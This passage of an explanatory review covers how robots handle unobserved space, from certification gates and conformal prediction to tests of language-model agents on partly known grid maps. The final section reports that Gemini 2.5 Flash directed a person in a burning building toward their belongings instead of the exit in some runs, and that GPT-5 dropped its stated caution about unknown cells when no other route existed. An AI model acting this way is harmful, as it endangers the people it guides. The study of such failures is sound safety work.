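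The robot needs to certify only the cells it is about to enter, not the whole map. It is slightly wider than a cell, so a step forward normally brings it into three new cells, one ahead of its next position and one on each side. If all three have certificates, it moves. Otherwise it scans again, and it gives up if 32 scans at one position aren't enough. Many cells need few extra scans when the robot reaches them, because it has been gathering evidence about them since they came into view.

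### Why the robot can keep checking

If the robot applied an ordinary statistical test after every scan, noise would eventually make some occupied cells look free. The threshold has to allow for this repeated testing.

A gambler starts with £1 and bets that a cell is free when it is actually occupied. Each scan multiplies the gambler's money by exp(−2Z/σ²). This multiplier is usually less than 1, because Z is usually positive for an occupied cell, but noise sometimes makes it much larger. If the noise is normally distributed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. The gambler's money is then a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next scan equals its current value.

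By Ville's inequality, a gambler who plays a fair game without going into debt has at most a 1/k chance of ever multiplying the starting money by k, however long the game lasts. The robot would certify the occupied cell as free only if the money reached 1/α pounds, so the chance of this error is at most α, no matter how many scans the robot takes.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which here is at most 0.05. If nothing else moves and the robot always knows its position, it can collide only by entering an occupied cell that the software has wrongly certified. The chance of a collision during a mission is therefore at most 5%.

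The union bound holds even if errors in different cells are related, but the martingale argument requires the noise in each new reading of a cell to be independent of the noise in earlier readings.

A stricter limit requires only slightly more scans, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the allowance. In 108 test missions, reducing the total allowance from 10% to 1% raised the average from 130 to 144 scans per mission.

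### What the gate achieved

Korchi and Waga compared this gate with other methods on 324 missions across 18 maps. These included taking fixed numbers of scans and waiting only until the estimated probability of an obstacle fell below a tuned limit.

| Method | Missions ending in a collision | Average scans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A\* | 11.73% | 48 |
| One scan per position | 8.64% | 51 |
| Two scans per position | 1.23% | 108 |
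| Four scans per position | 0 | 224 |
| Eight scans per position | 0 | 433 |
| Probability limit | 2.78% | 55 |
| Sequential gate | 0 | 123 |

Every mission without a collision reached its goal. The gate used 45% fewer scans than the four-scan rule, or 43–44% fewer when both used the same route settings. The saving was 71% at σ = 0.6 but only 14% at σ = 1.2, where most cells needed more evidence. (How much a run of missions without collisions can prove is a question for the section on testing.)

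In 216 further missions on 12 new maps, the gate and the four-scan rule each reached the goal 208 times. The gate's eight failures were all timeouts, while the four-scan rule had six timeouts and two collisions. Plain A\* collided 82 times.

Korchi and Waga also tried giving larger error allowances to cells near the rectangle between the start and the goal, where the robot was most likely to go. This cut the number of scans by a further 12%, but the robot reached two fewer goals. In both extra failures, it wandered until it hit the 512-move limit. With the original gate, the robot had completed one of these missions in 53 moves.

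### When the errors repeat

Two harder tests had 54 missions each. One increased the random noise to σ = 1.5, and the other gave cells a persistent bias, an error that stays the same from scan to scan.

| Test | Method | Arrived | Collided | Could not verify | No route found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random noise | Sequential gate | 40 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| More random noise | Four scans | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
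| Persistent bias | Sequential gate | 0 | 0 | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | Four scans | 30 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

With more random noise, the guarantee still held, but the robot often failed to arrive. A free cell needed 17 or 18 scans on average, and some could by chance need more than 32, the most the robot would take before giving up. The four-scan rule did better at this noise level, completing every mission without a collision.

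With the gate, the robot completed no missions under persistent bias. It stopped in 52 because it could not certify its next step, and it found no route in the other two. Suppose, for example, that bias makes a free cell's readings average −0.2 instead of −1, with σ = 1.2. The evidence then falls by only 0.28 per scan, so certifying the cell takes about 56 scans, well over the limit at one position.

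The 5% limit may not have held, even though there were no collisions. If bias made an occupied cell's readings average −0.5 instead of +1, the software would certify the cell as free after about 22 scans, an error that the formula gives a probability of at most 1 in 5.2 million. The robot probably avoided such cells mainly because it didn't get far. It took only 77 scans per mission on average, including up to 32 at the place where it stopped.

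Repeated scans can average out random noise, but if the error is the same in every scan, they only make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. As with the glass door earlier, a different type of sensor would help more, and a view from another angle might too. Korchi and Waga suggest developing rules that allow for bias, but they haven't yet tested any.

### Exploring only where the robot can return

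Some hazards are hard to judge from a distance. A rover may not know how steep a patch of ground is until it gets there, so it has to use the patches it has already measured to infer which neighbouring ones are safe.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) introduced the SafeMDP algorithm for this purpose in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model of the states a robot can be in, the actions it can take and where each action leads. A Gaussian process estimates a quantity across a map from scattered measurements, on the assumption that nearby places have similar values. Its estimates become less certain farther from the measurements.

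SafeMDP starts from a small area known to be safe. For every other place, the Gaussian process gives a range of likely safety values, and the algorithm judges safety by the worst value in that range. It can also use a limit on how quickly the ground changes. For example, if the rover can handle a slope of 25°, the slope here is at most 15°, and the slope changes by at most 2° per metre, then everything within 5 m is safe.

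The rover enters a new place only if the place passes this test, the rover can reach it from the area already cleared, and there is a route back through cleared ground. The algorithm then looks for cleared places where a good measurement could clear more ground. It sends the rover to the most uncertain of these, updates the map and repeats.

The return condition guards against traps such as craters. A rover may drive safely down the side, one step at a time, and then find every way out too steep to climb. In an earlier simulation on Mars terrain, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that an explorer without safety constraints promptly got stuck in a crater. An explorer held to a safety level of 98% covered more ground, but safe exploration was impossible at 100%.

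Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe place and eventually explores all the ground it can safely reach, up to a set tolerance. They tested it on a height map of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars that included a hill too steep for a rover to climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater.

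They then removed parts of the algorithm. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe way onward. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. When it measured the most uncertain safe places without considering whether this could give it access to new ground, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

However, the test used a looser safety margin than the proof requires, because the full margin makes the rover very cautious. The margin was about 1.4 standard deviations as the paper defines it, so if the model is right, a place that only just passes has roughly an 8% chance of being unsafe. The team also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. The result shows the method can work on realistic terrain, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

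### Later versions

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, extended the approach to hazards that change over time. The safe area can then shrink until the robot has no safe move left, so they designed their algorithm to plan for the worst case and keep as many safe places available as possible. They tested it in two simulations, one using real lunar terrain.

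SafeMDP also treats exploration as the goal, while a rover usually has other tasks to complete. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced SNO-MDP, which explores safely and then seeks the most rewarding places within the area it has found to be safe. In the paper's Mars simulation, SafeMDP collected only 34% of the reward available to a planner that knew the terrain and rewards in advance, and SNO-MDP collected more than SafeMDP.

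Gaussian processes are also slow. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the totals for cells close to it, so the time per update stays constant. The algorithm keeps the return condition.

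In a Mars simulation, the new method took 0.79 s of computing time to explore and had no safety violations. A version of SNO-MDP took 10.73 s and had one violation. However, the new method needs more measurements, which could matter more than computing time if the rover has to drive to each one.

Murali and colleagues still require someone to know in advance how quickly safety can change from one place to the next. That may be reasonable for a smooth hillside, but it suits a hospital poorly. After thirty metres of level floor, a Gaussian process would predict that the next metre is safe, even if a flight of steps begins there.

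## Predicting what lies in unobserved space

A Gaussian process relies on nearby places being alike, but buildings have many other regularities. Usually, corridors keep their width, walls meet at right angles, and rows of identical doors continue. A neural network trained on enough buildings can learn these patterns and use them to estimate what lies in cells the robot hasn't observed.

For the hospital robot, the network would take the grid around the junction, with the corridor still grey, and return the probability that each grey cell contains an obstacle. It would probably give low values down the middle of the corridor and high values where the walls would continue, but it could not reveal a bed that a porter left there this morning.

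### How a network learns to fill in a map

Training requires pairs of maps, one with gaps and one more complete. *Learning-based 3D Occupancy Prediction for Autonomous Navigation in Occluded Environments* describes an easy way to make them. The team cut 3D scans of 80 real buildings into blocks of 4 × 4 × 2 m, then simulated a robot crossing each block and scanning once per metre. They marked any cell that the simulated scans missed as unknown. Their network, OPNet, takes the map with gaps as input and is trained to match the more complete one. Errors in the hidden cells count three times as much as errors in most others.

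In buildings kept out of training, OPNet found 81.6% of the hidden obstacle cells, and 77.6% of the hidden cells it marked as obstacles were correct. Errors occurred mainly where the robot had no observations, or at surfaces that the network made slightly too thick or too thin. OPNet is therefore more useful for completing the back of a partly seen cupboard than for predicting a room behind a closed door.

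A single predicted map also doesn't show how many other layouts would fit the same observations. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) uses a model that generates several plausible maps, which agree near observed areas and differ in unexplored ones. If all 20 sampled maps continue the hospital corridor for 5 m but only 12 continue it to the ward, the planner can estimate a roughly 60% chance that the corridor leads there.

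### What the planner gains

Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues (2019), in *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, used predictions to prepare a simulated car for corners it could not yet see. They trained a network on 75 random mazes and tested it on 30 others. Their planner computes a trajectory all the way to the goal, through both observed and unknown space. Each metre through unknown space incurs a penalty proportional to 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the predicted probability of an obstacle. The penalty is therefore twice as high at φ = 0.5 as at φ = 0, and ten times as high at φ = 0.9. A small constant keeps the penalty finite, so a wrong prediction cannot rule out the only route.

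The car took 7 to 8% longer than the fastest possible trajectory on a complete map. A simple planner that headed for the part of the frontier nearest the goal did worse, especially at high speeds, because it had to brake hard at corners. But the safe planner of Janson and colleagues, which used no learned predictions, was about as fast through the mazes. The car's clearest advantage over that planner was in computing time. Each of the car's planning steps took 0.5 s, about an eleventh as long as a step of the safe planner.

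OPNet's team tested their predictions on a simulated drone among random obstacles, with 100 flights for each row of this table.

| Setting | Unknown space | Flights that succeeded | Average time | Emergency stops per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Free | 86% | 11.8 s | 1.50 |
| Room | Occupied | 70% | 20.2 s | 4.34 |
| Room | Predicted | 92% | 11.8 s | 0.26 |
| Corridor | Free | 93% | 17.3 s | 0.21 |
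| Corridor | Occupied | 63% | 22.4 s | 1.90 |
| Corridor | Predicted | 90% | 17.5 s | 0.06 |

Prediction did much better than pessimism in both settings. It led to fewer emergency stops than optimism, but the two methods' success rates are too close to tell apart with this number of flights.

*Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (Mahesh, Poyrazoglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines prediction with hints about the route. A simulated robot receives instructions such as "sharp right turn", much as a rally co-driver warns of the next bend before the driver can see it. A network then predicts the region that would become visible from the edge of the robot's current view, and a point within that region to head for.

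In the most winding maps, the network's predictions raised the success rate at 3 m/s from 42% to 78%. The rate was 88% when the robot had the true map of the predicted region and the true point to head for. At 2 m/s, the predictions raised the success rate only from 80% to 82%, which suggests that they help mainly when the robot is moving too fast to react to what it sees. The network also relied on hints from software that had the complete map, so the results don't show what it could do alone.

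### Predicted free space that is not there

The main danger is that the network predicts free floor where there isn't any. Suppose 1 in 200 corridors in the training data has steps going down just out of view. A network that always predicts level floor is right 99.5% of the time, so training does little to change that prediction. If the planner treats the prediction as an observation, the robot can approach the steps at full speed.

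The usual safeguard, as in Janson and colleagues' policy, is to let the robot use predictions to choose its route but move only through space it has observed to be free. Elhafsi and colleagues adopt this safeguard, so their car never drives the part of the trajectory that crosses unknown space. That part only affects how the car positions itself for the next corner.

*SEA* (Ding, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for a robot that explores homes. One network fills in the map around the robot, and another estimates how reliable each filled-in cell is. The robot uses both predictions to choose where to go next, but plans its path using only the observed map. In 500 steps it covered 111.7 m², compared with 104.5 m² for the next best method. Removing the filled-in map cut this to 109.1 m², and removing the reliability map cut it to 106.6 m². Knowing where the predictions were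 doubtful seems to have helped more than the predictions themselves. *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (2026) also predicts how reliable inferred structure is, and uses this to decide when the robot should look again.

The safeguard limits how much speed a prediction can add. When Elhafsi and colleagues cut the sensor range to 2.5 m, every method was slow, even with perfect predictions.

Some systems don't keep observed and predicted space separate. OPNet's predictions feed directly into the collision check, which treats cells that are neither observed nor predicted as free. This makes the robot more careful than an optimistic planner would, because it adds predicted obstacles in unobserved space, but it also lets the robot plan paths through space that a pessimistic planner would avoid because no sensor has checked it. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy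 Map Synthesis* (2025) also adds predictions to the map that existing planners use, and leaves planners that can distinguish predicted from observed space to future work.

A network can also predict obstacles that don't exist. *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on a simulated robot that maps 3D scenes. At two of the viewpoints the robot's planner chose, imaginary surfaces made up 54% and 35% of what it expected to gain by looking. The paper's filter drops a predicted surface once the camera's view has covered it at least twice without measuring any surface nearby. At two starting positions where the robot had done badly, the filter raised the mapped share of the scene from 31% to 47% and from 84% to 96%.

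However, if the obstacle is real, dropping it from the collision check can let the robot plan a path through it. The team therefore suggests first reducing the obstacle's influence on where the robot looks, and keeping it in the collision check until there is stronger evidence that the spot is empty, such as a sensor beam passing through it.

More accurate predictions may also help less than expected. When the same team gave the planner a perfect map, the robot covered the scene faster, but its final coverage rose by only 3 percentage points. *MAPLE* (Aladum and Ahmed, 2026), which generates possible floor plans without any training, also found that more accurate maps do not necessarily lead to better exploration.

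### Trusting the network only in familiar scenes

A planner can let a robot move too fast to stop within observed space if the estimated chance of a collision is low. Charles Richter, William Vega-Brown and Nicholas Roy developed such a planner in 2015. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, it learns collision probabilities from the robot's action and hand-chosen features of its surroundings, then weighs them against travel time.

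The method starts from a cautious estimate, or prior, based on whether the robot could stop in known-free space. It then adjusts this estimate using examples from similar situations. In simplified form:

estimated risk = (w × prior risk + collisions in similar examples) / (w + number of similar examples)

Here w is the weight given to the prior. Suppose w is 5 and the prior risk of taking a blind corner at speed is 0.9. If the training data contain 95 similar examples, one of which ended in a collision, the estimated risk falls to 5.5 / 100, or 5.5%. If they contain no similar examples, the estimate stays at 90% and the robot slows down.

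In familiar surroundings, the robot was 80% faster than with a planner that had to guarantee safety, and it exceeded 8 m/s in cluttered indoor spaces. But this is the learned method that had to accept a 5% chance of collision to match the speed of Janson and colleagues' safe policy.

In 2017, Richter and Roy replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network that estimates collision risk from camera images. Such networks can make confident but meaningless predictions for images unlike their training data, so the robot also needs a test for unfamiliar scenes. Richter and Roy used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, which it does well only for familiar kinds of image. When the reconstruction error is too large, the robot ignores the collision network and returns to its cautious prior.

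This robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline in familiar types of environment. In unfamiliar ones it drove cautiously and collected images for further training, so it didn't stay slow there permanently.

However, novelty detection depends on how a scene looks, and a dangerous scene can look familiar. If the hospital corridor resembles those in the training data but has steps at the far end, the autoencoder will reconstruct the image well and the robot will rely on the collision network.

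### Planning for the worst ground

Off-road, a robot's sensors may show the ground clearly without showing how well its wheels will grip. Traction, the fraction of its commanded speed that the robot achieves, is one measure of grip. A network can learn to predict traction from past drives, but the predicted average can hide a small chance of getting stuck.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose a rover can cross 30 m of gravel, where its traction is always 0.7, or 30 m of wet grass. On the grass, traction is 0.9 in eight cases out of ten, 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other.

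| Ground | Average traction | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wet grass | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A planner that uses the average chooses the grass, while one that uses the worst 20% chooses the gravel. At a commanded speed of 2 m/s, the gravel takes 21 s, but the grass takes 100 s if its traction is 0.15. Choosing 20% is a judgement about how much risk to accept. At 100%, CVaR is the same as the average.

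EVORA, an off-road system that Xiaoyi Cai and colleagues published in 2024, uses a network to predict a distribution over possible traction values. Its planner then simulates each candidate trajectory using the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of traction. In simulation and on wheeled and legged robots, this worked better than assuming no slip or average traction.

The wet grass has a known spread of outcomes, but CVaR is of little use on terrain unlike the training data, where the predicted distribution may itself be wrong. EVORA therefore also estimates how closely the terrain's features resemble those in the training data. When the match is poor, the planner penalises trajectories across that ground, even if the predicted traction is high. Avoiding unfamiliar ground is sensible on a single trip, but it means the robot collects no data there. Richter and Roy's robot instead continues slowly,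 so it still collects data.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

The methods so far estimate risk, but they don't ensure that events with a predicted risk of 5% happen 5% of the time. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to turn a model's scores into prediction sets with a stated error rate. It doesn't require the model to be good, though a bad model produces large sets.

Suppose that a detector draws boxes around obstacles, and that the boxes are sometimes too small. To choose a safety margin that is large enough in 90% of new rooms:

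1. Collect 19 rooms that are typical of where the robot will work, and measure the true positions of the obstacles.
2. For each room, find the smallest margin that makes the enlarged boxes cover all the obstacles. This is the room's score.
3. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 18th score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If it is 0.6 m, enlarge every box in new rooms by 0.6 m.

The new room's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th-smallest of the 19 existing scores. This assumes only that the new room comes from the same source as the others. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 rooms, because with only 19 the calculation would require a 20th score.

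*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a four-legged robot that walks among chairs. A detector may work from the doorway but fail from beside a table, and the robot's planner determines which views the detector gets. The team therefore scored each of 400 simulated rooms by the detector's worst error across 2,000 positions, so the guarantee holds whichever of these positions the robot visits. If they had calibrated on average errors, a change of route could have invalidated the guarantee.

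For a target of 85%, this gave a margin of 0.73 m on every side of each box. A margin that large would close many gaps, but the robot recovers space as it moves. If the enlarged boxes contain the obstacles from every position, any spot outside the boxes from even one position is free. The software therefore keeps a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it so.

The robot was safe in 27 of 30 real chair arrangements that the detector had not encountered. Calibrating on average errors gave a margin of only 0.02 m, and the robot using that margin hit a chair in half of its trials. Twenty-seven safe trials out of 30 are consistent with a true safety rate from about 73% to 98%, so the result supports the 85% target without confirming it precisely.

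The guarantee applies across different rooms, not across repeated trips through the same room. If a hospital ward is one of the 15% of places where the margin is too small, the robot may make the same mistake there every day.

### When the safe distance depends on the object

A robot should usually keep further from a person than from a tree. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to give each map cell a set of possible labels instead of one. The planner applies the largest safety distance required by any label in the set. In the simulations, the required distance was 4 m for a person and 0.5 m for a tree. When a person stood partly hidden among trees, the most likely label was "tree", but the set also contained "person", so the planner applied the 4 m distance.

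Calibration used 50 simulated outdoor environments, and testing used 61 others. With a target of 90%, the label sets were correct throughout in 55 of the 61 test environments, and the robot completed its mission safely in 59. The second figure can exceed the first because a wrong label does no harm if the robot never goes near that cell. A planner that used only the most likely label succeeded in 40 environments. The safer routes were longer, averaging 72 m compared with 49 m.

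This method requires a fixed list of labels. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) lets the list grow while the robot works. Each map cell stores a numerical description of what the camera saw, and a vision-language model converts each label into the same kind of description. A label enters the cell's set if the distance between the two descriptions is below a threshold. Adding a label leaves the existing distances unchanged, whereas in the older method it changes the probabilities of all the other labels. In the paper's test, the older method's label sets always contained the true label when the list had one label and never contained it when the list had four.

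CoSMO also adjusts its threshold as the robot moves. A larger model, which they call the expert, supplies the correct labels after a delay. The software then checks whether the threshold would have included them and updates its error allowance:

new allowance = old allowance + 0.05 × (0.1 − error)

The error is 1 if any nearby cell's true label was left out, and 0 otherwise. Each success raises the allowance by 0.005, which makes the sets smaller, and each failure lowers it by 0.045, which makes them larger. Nine successes cancel one failure, so the long-run error rate settles at 10%.

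If the allowance starts at 0.1, the proof guarantees that the actual error rate is within 19/T of 10% after T steps. That is within 19 percentage points after 100 steps and within 1 point after 1,900. This guarantee holds for any sequence of scenes, but it would also hold for a useless model, because the threshold can always rise until the set includes every label.

For safety, the proof gives a limit on the long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to something:

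α + τΔ + 2ε

Here α is the 10% target, τ is the expert's delay in steps, Δ is the most the distribution of scores can change per step, and ε allows for dependence between successive steps. With assumed values of τ = 10, Δ = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 17%. The proof also assumes that the expert is right, that the robot detects every obstacle near it, and that the list already contains the true labels. Because the limit applies to steps rather than whole trips, a robot can meet it and still come too close at some point on every trip.

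The main test had 2,195 simulated trips in homes. A trip ended as soon as the robot entered the safety zone around a hazard, such as the area within 0.5 m of a table.

| Method | Trips ending too close to a hazard | Trips reaching every target |
|---|---|---|
| No safety labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Largest margin around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO, correct expert | 9.8% | 13.8% |
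| CoSMO, ordinary object detector as expert | 10.5% | 16.5% |

CoSMO cut violations by 62% compared with the planner that had no safety labels. Compared with using the most likely label, it reduced completed trips and violations by the same proportion, so both methods completed about 1.4 trips per violation. Many of the incomplete trips ended with the robot stuck because the enlarged obstacles blocked doorways. Wang and colleagues expect a smaller drop in completed trips in more spacious places, such as hospital corridors.

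On a real four-legged robot, the label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time. The robot still came too close to a hazard in 5 of 30 trials and reached its goal in 14.

### Hazards that are not yet on the list

CoSMO starts with an empty list, so at first it keeps no extra distance from anything. Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep an extra margin around every unidentified obstacle until the expert has named it. They tried margins of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 m over 330 trips, with and without a delay in the expert's answers. Between 9.4% and 12.1% of trips ended too close to a hazard, and wider margins gave no consistent benefit.

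This is probably because few violations happened before discovery. There were none without a delay and two in each setting with a delay of 50 steps. The expert labelled the robot's surroundings at every step, and the five hazard types were common household objects. A rare hazard and a slower expert could give a different result. Wider margins also don't help when an unlisted hazard resembles something already on the list, because the cell then gets the distance for the wrong object.

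### Calibrated errors and unseen space

These three guarantees cover mistakes about things in view. Dixit and colleagues leave hidden chairs out of their calibration and rely on Janson and colleagues' planner to keep the robot out of inevitable collision states with respect to unseen space. CoSMO's proof assumes that the camera covers everything in the robot's immediate neighbourhood.

Sundarsingh and colleagues treat cells beyond the sensor's range as free when planning, but require each move to be shorter than that range. They also assume that the sensor covers all directions and that a cell within range is free if it has no reading. Their simulated robot had only a forward-facing camera, but they observed no failures from its limited view. In the hospital corridor, however, a robot that assumes cells without readings are free would treat the space behind a linen trolley as free floor,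 and this error would not count against the 90% target.

A robot with calibrated perception therefore still needs a separate rule for space it has not observed, such as the certified cells described in the previous section. (Conformal prediction can also help a robot decide when to ask a person, which a later section covers.)

### When the new place is different

One objection to conformal prediction is that its guarantee no longer applies in places unlike those used for calibration, which is where robots need it most. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this by changing the number and positions of the trees and simulating dusk and dawn. The number of environments with correct label sets fell from 55 to 49 out of 61, or 80%, so the mapping guarantee failed to meet its 90% target. Safe missions fell only from 59 to 57, staying above 90% because the robot had some margin to spare.

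Moderate differences between the calibration and deployment environments may be manageable. In the chair experiment, the robot still met its target in real rooms after calibration in simulation. Calibrating on local data is better where possible. A hospital could measure 50 of its own rooms, but it would have to repeat the work if it changed its furniture or sensors.

CoSMO recalibrates continuously so that its threshold can follow gradual changes. How well this works depends on the expert that supplies the labels. In a smaller test with an 80% target, violations rose from 8.2% of trips with correct labels to 13.0% with labels from an object detector. Using the most likely label without calibration gave 12.4%. The difference was much smaller in the main test, so some of it may be due to chance.

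Recalibration also responds to errors only after they happen. That is acceptable if an error means passing a table at 40 cm instead of 50 cm, because the robot can widen its margins afterwards. But a robot that mistakes a flight of stairs for level floor may fall and be unable to continue, leaving it no chance to bring its average error rate back to 10%. For such hazards, novelty detection with a cautious fallback is a better response to an unfamiliar place, and requiring the robot to observe the floor before driving onto it is better still.

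## How language-model agents treat blank parts of a map

A conventional planner keeps a robot off unobserved floor because a programmer gave it that rule. Some robots now take directions from a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, or from a vision-language model, which also accepts images. These models have no preset value for unknown cells, so how they treat those cells depends on their training, their instructions and the format of the map they are given.

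### What the model receives

Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the software writes a prompt containing the task, the permitted actions and a description of the surroundings. The model replies in text, and the software extracts an action from the reply and carries it out. The reply may give a single move, a whole route or a destination.

The hospital's blank corridor could reach the model in three forms. In a text grid, where each character stands for a cell, it would be a row of question marks. In an image, it would be a patch of one colour. In a list of the rooms and objects the robot has found, it might be missing because the robot hasn't visited it.

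In Nav2, settings determine how an unknown cell affects a route, but a question mark in a language model's prompt has no fixed effect. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) gave its models a glossary that described walls as impassable, dots as free cells and question marks only as unexplored tiles. The models had to infer whether a route could cross an unexplored tile.

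### Two maps with question marks

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested which assumption models make about unknown cells. They gave five models text maps with a start, a goal, obstacles and free cells, and asked for a safe route, both drawn on the map and written as coordinates. Two of the maps also had unknown cells. On Map 1, some routes to the goal crossed unknown cells and others avoided them. On Map 2, every route crossed at least one.

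Each model attempted each map 100 times, at a setting that let its answers vary. To pass, a route had to connect start and goal without diagonal moves, avoid obstacles, leave the rest of the map unchanged and match its own coordinates, but it didn't have to be short. The model could assume that unknown cells were passable or impassable, as long as its answer fit the assumption. On Map 2, it could pass either by drawing a route through an unknown cell or by treating unknown cells as blocked and reporting that no route existed.

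| Model | Easy map, all cells known | Normal map, all cells known | Hard map, all cells known | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 93% | 73% | 90% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three models that failed every run on the maps with unknown cells also failed every run on the normal and hard maps without them. They could not draw a valid route on a map of any difficulty, so their scores of zero are little evidence of how they treat unknown space.

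On Map 1, GPT-5 stated in all 100 runs that it assumed unknown cells were impassable, which Han and colleagues call "a stable safety-first bias". On Map 2, it kept to that assumption in only 27 runs, reporting that no path existed. Since 93 runs passed, it must have drawn a valid route through an unknown cell in about 66 of them.

GPT-5 therefore avoided unknown cells whenever it had another way to the goal, and usually crossed them when it didn't. That can be reasonable, since the hospital robot has a better reason to try the corridor when a closed fire door blocks the 100 m route. But a flight of steps is just as dangerous when the other route is closed, so an assumption that the agent drops when it has no other route cannot serve as a safety rule. A technician who tested GPT-5 only on maps like Map 1 could run it 100 times and wrongly conclude that it never enters unmapped space.

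In another of the paper's tests that set a goal against safety, the models had to direct someone out of a burning building. In the harder version, they were also told that the person's thesis materials were inside. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person towards the documents instead of the exit in 32 of 100 runs. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time.

The scoring on Map 2 measures consistency more than caution. Because it accepts either assumption, a model that always treated unknown cells as free could score 100%. Nothing lies behind the question marks, so a wrong guess has no consequences. The model also cannot look first or ask someone, which would often be the best response in a real building. The test used only two maps and models from 2024 and 2025, so the result is better evidence that a model's default can change than of how often it does.

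Some of the failures were unrelated to unknown cells. GPT-5's failures on Map 2 included diagonal moves, which the task prohibited. In 97% of its Map 1 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated unknown cells as impassable, but on Map 2 it often drew routes through obstacles or garbled the map.

### Moving through a partly revealed grid

In those tests, the model planned a whole route at once. A robot usually learns more as it moves, so Sandfuchs and colleagues had nine models choose one step at a time on a 19-by-21 grid. After every move, the simulator revealed the 5-by-5 block of cells around the robot. The models could not write code or call a route planner. For prompts with five worked examples, the table gives the share of runs that reached the goal within 400 steps and the average number of steps in those runs. Each model had 13 runs per layout.

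| Model | Easy (shortest route 26) | Medium (shortest route 25) | Hard (shortest route 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 26 steps | 100%, 44 steps | 100%, 32 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100%, 28 steps | 100%, 46 steps | 100%, 40 steps |
| GPT-5-mini | 100%, 28 steps | 0 | 100%, 50 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31%, 160 steps | 8%, 183 steps | 54%, 123 steps |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38%, 91 steps | 0 | 0 |
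| Random moves | 8%, 282 steps | 3%, 316 steps | 8%, 283 steps |

The three models that did best all generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reasoning didn't guarantee success, since DeepSeek-R1 also reasons but did worse. Model size mattered less than reasoning. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but in the medium layout without examples it revealed only 16% of the grid when told to explore, while random moves revealed 46%. Like several other models, it favoured moving up and right, which trapped it in corners, where some loops lasted more than 100 steps.

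GPT-5 took 44 steps in the medium layout, where the shortest route was 25, but only an agent with the complete map could be sure of finding that route. A conventional replanner such as D\* Lite might also have entered one of the layout's dead-end bays. The study compares the models with random moves and with perfect knowledge, but not with a conventional replanner, so it doesn't show how much of the extra distance was avoidable.

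It also tests route choice more than caution. The robot always sees two cells in every direction, so it never steps into an unknown cell. It can break a safety rule only by walking into a visible wall, which the prompt allows "under no circumstances". Most of the openly available models still hit walls. Only GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had few or no wall collisions, and only when they had a goal to reach.

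*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked inside three smaller models to find out why agents loop. The robot crossed a five-by-five grid and could see only the four neighbouring cells, though it remembered earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 13% of maps and at some point went back and forth between the same moves on 81%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B reached the goal on 58% and looped this way on 42%.

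The team trained a simple statistical readout that used the model's internal activity to predict the remaining distance after each possible move. In 34 to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the readout identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The models' internal activity apparently contained much of the map information needed to choose well, but the models often didn't use it. Whether a model can describe the map correctly is therefore a poor test of whether it will move sensibly.

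Luo and colleagues define the best move by treating unrevealed cells as free, as an optimistic planner would. A model that went around an unknown cell as a precaution could therefore be marked wrong.

### The colour of unseen space

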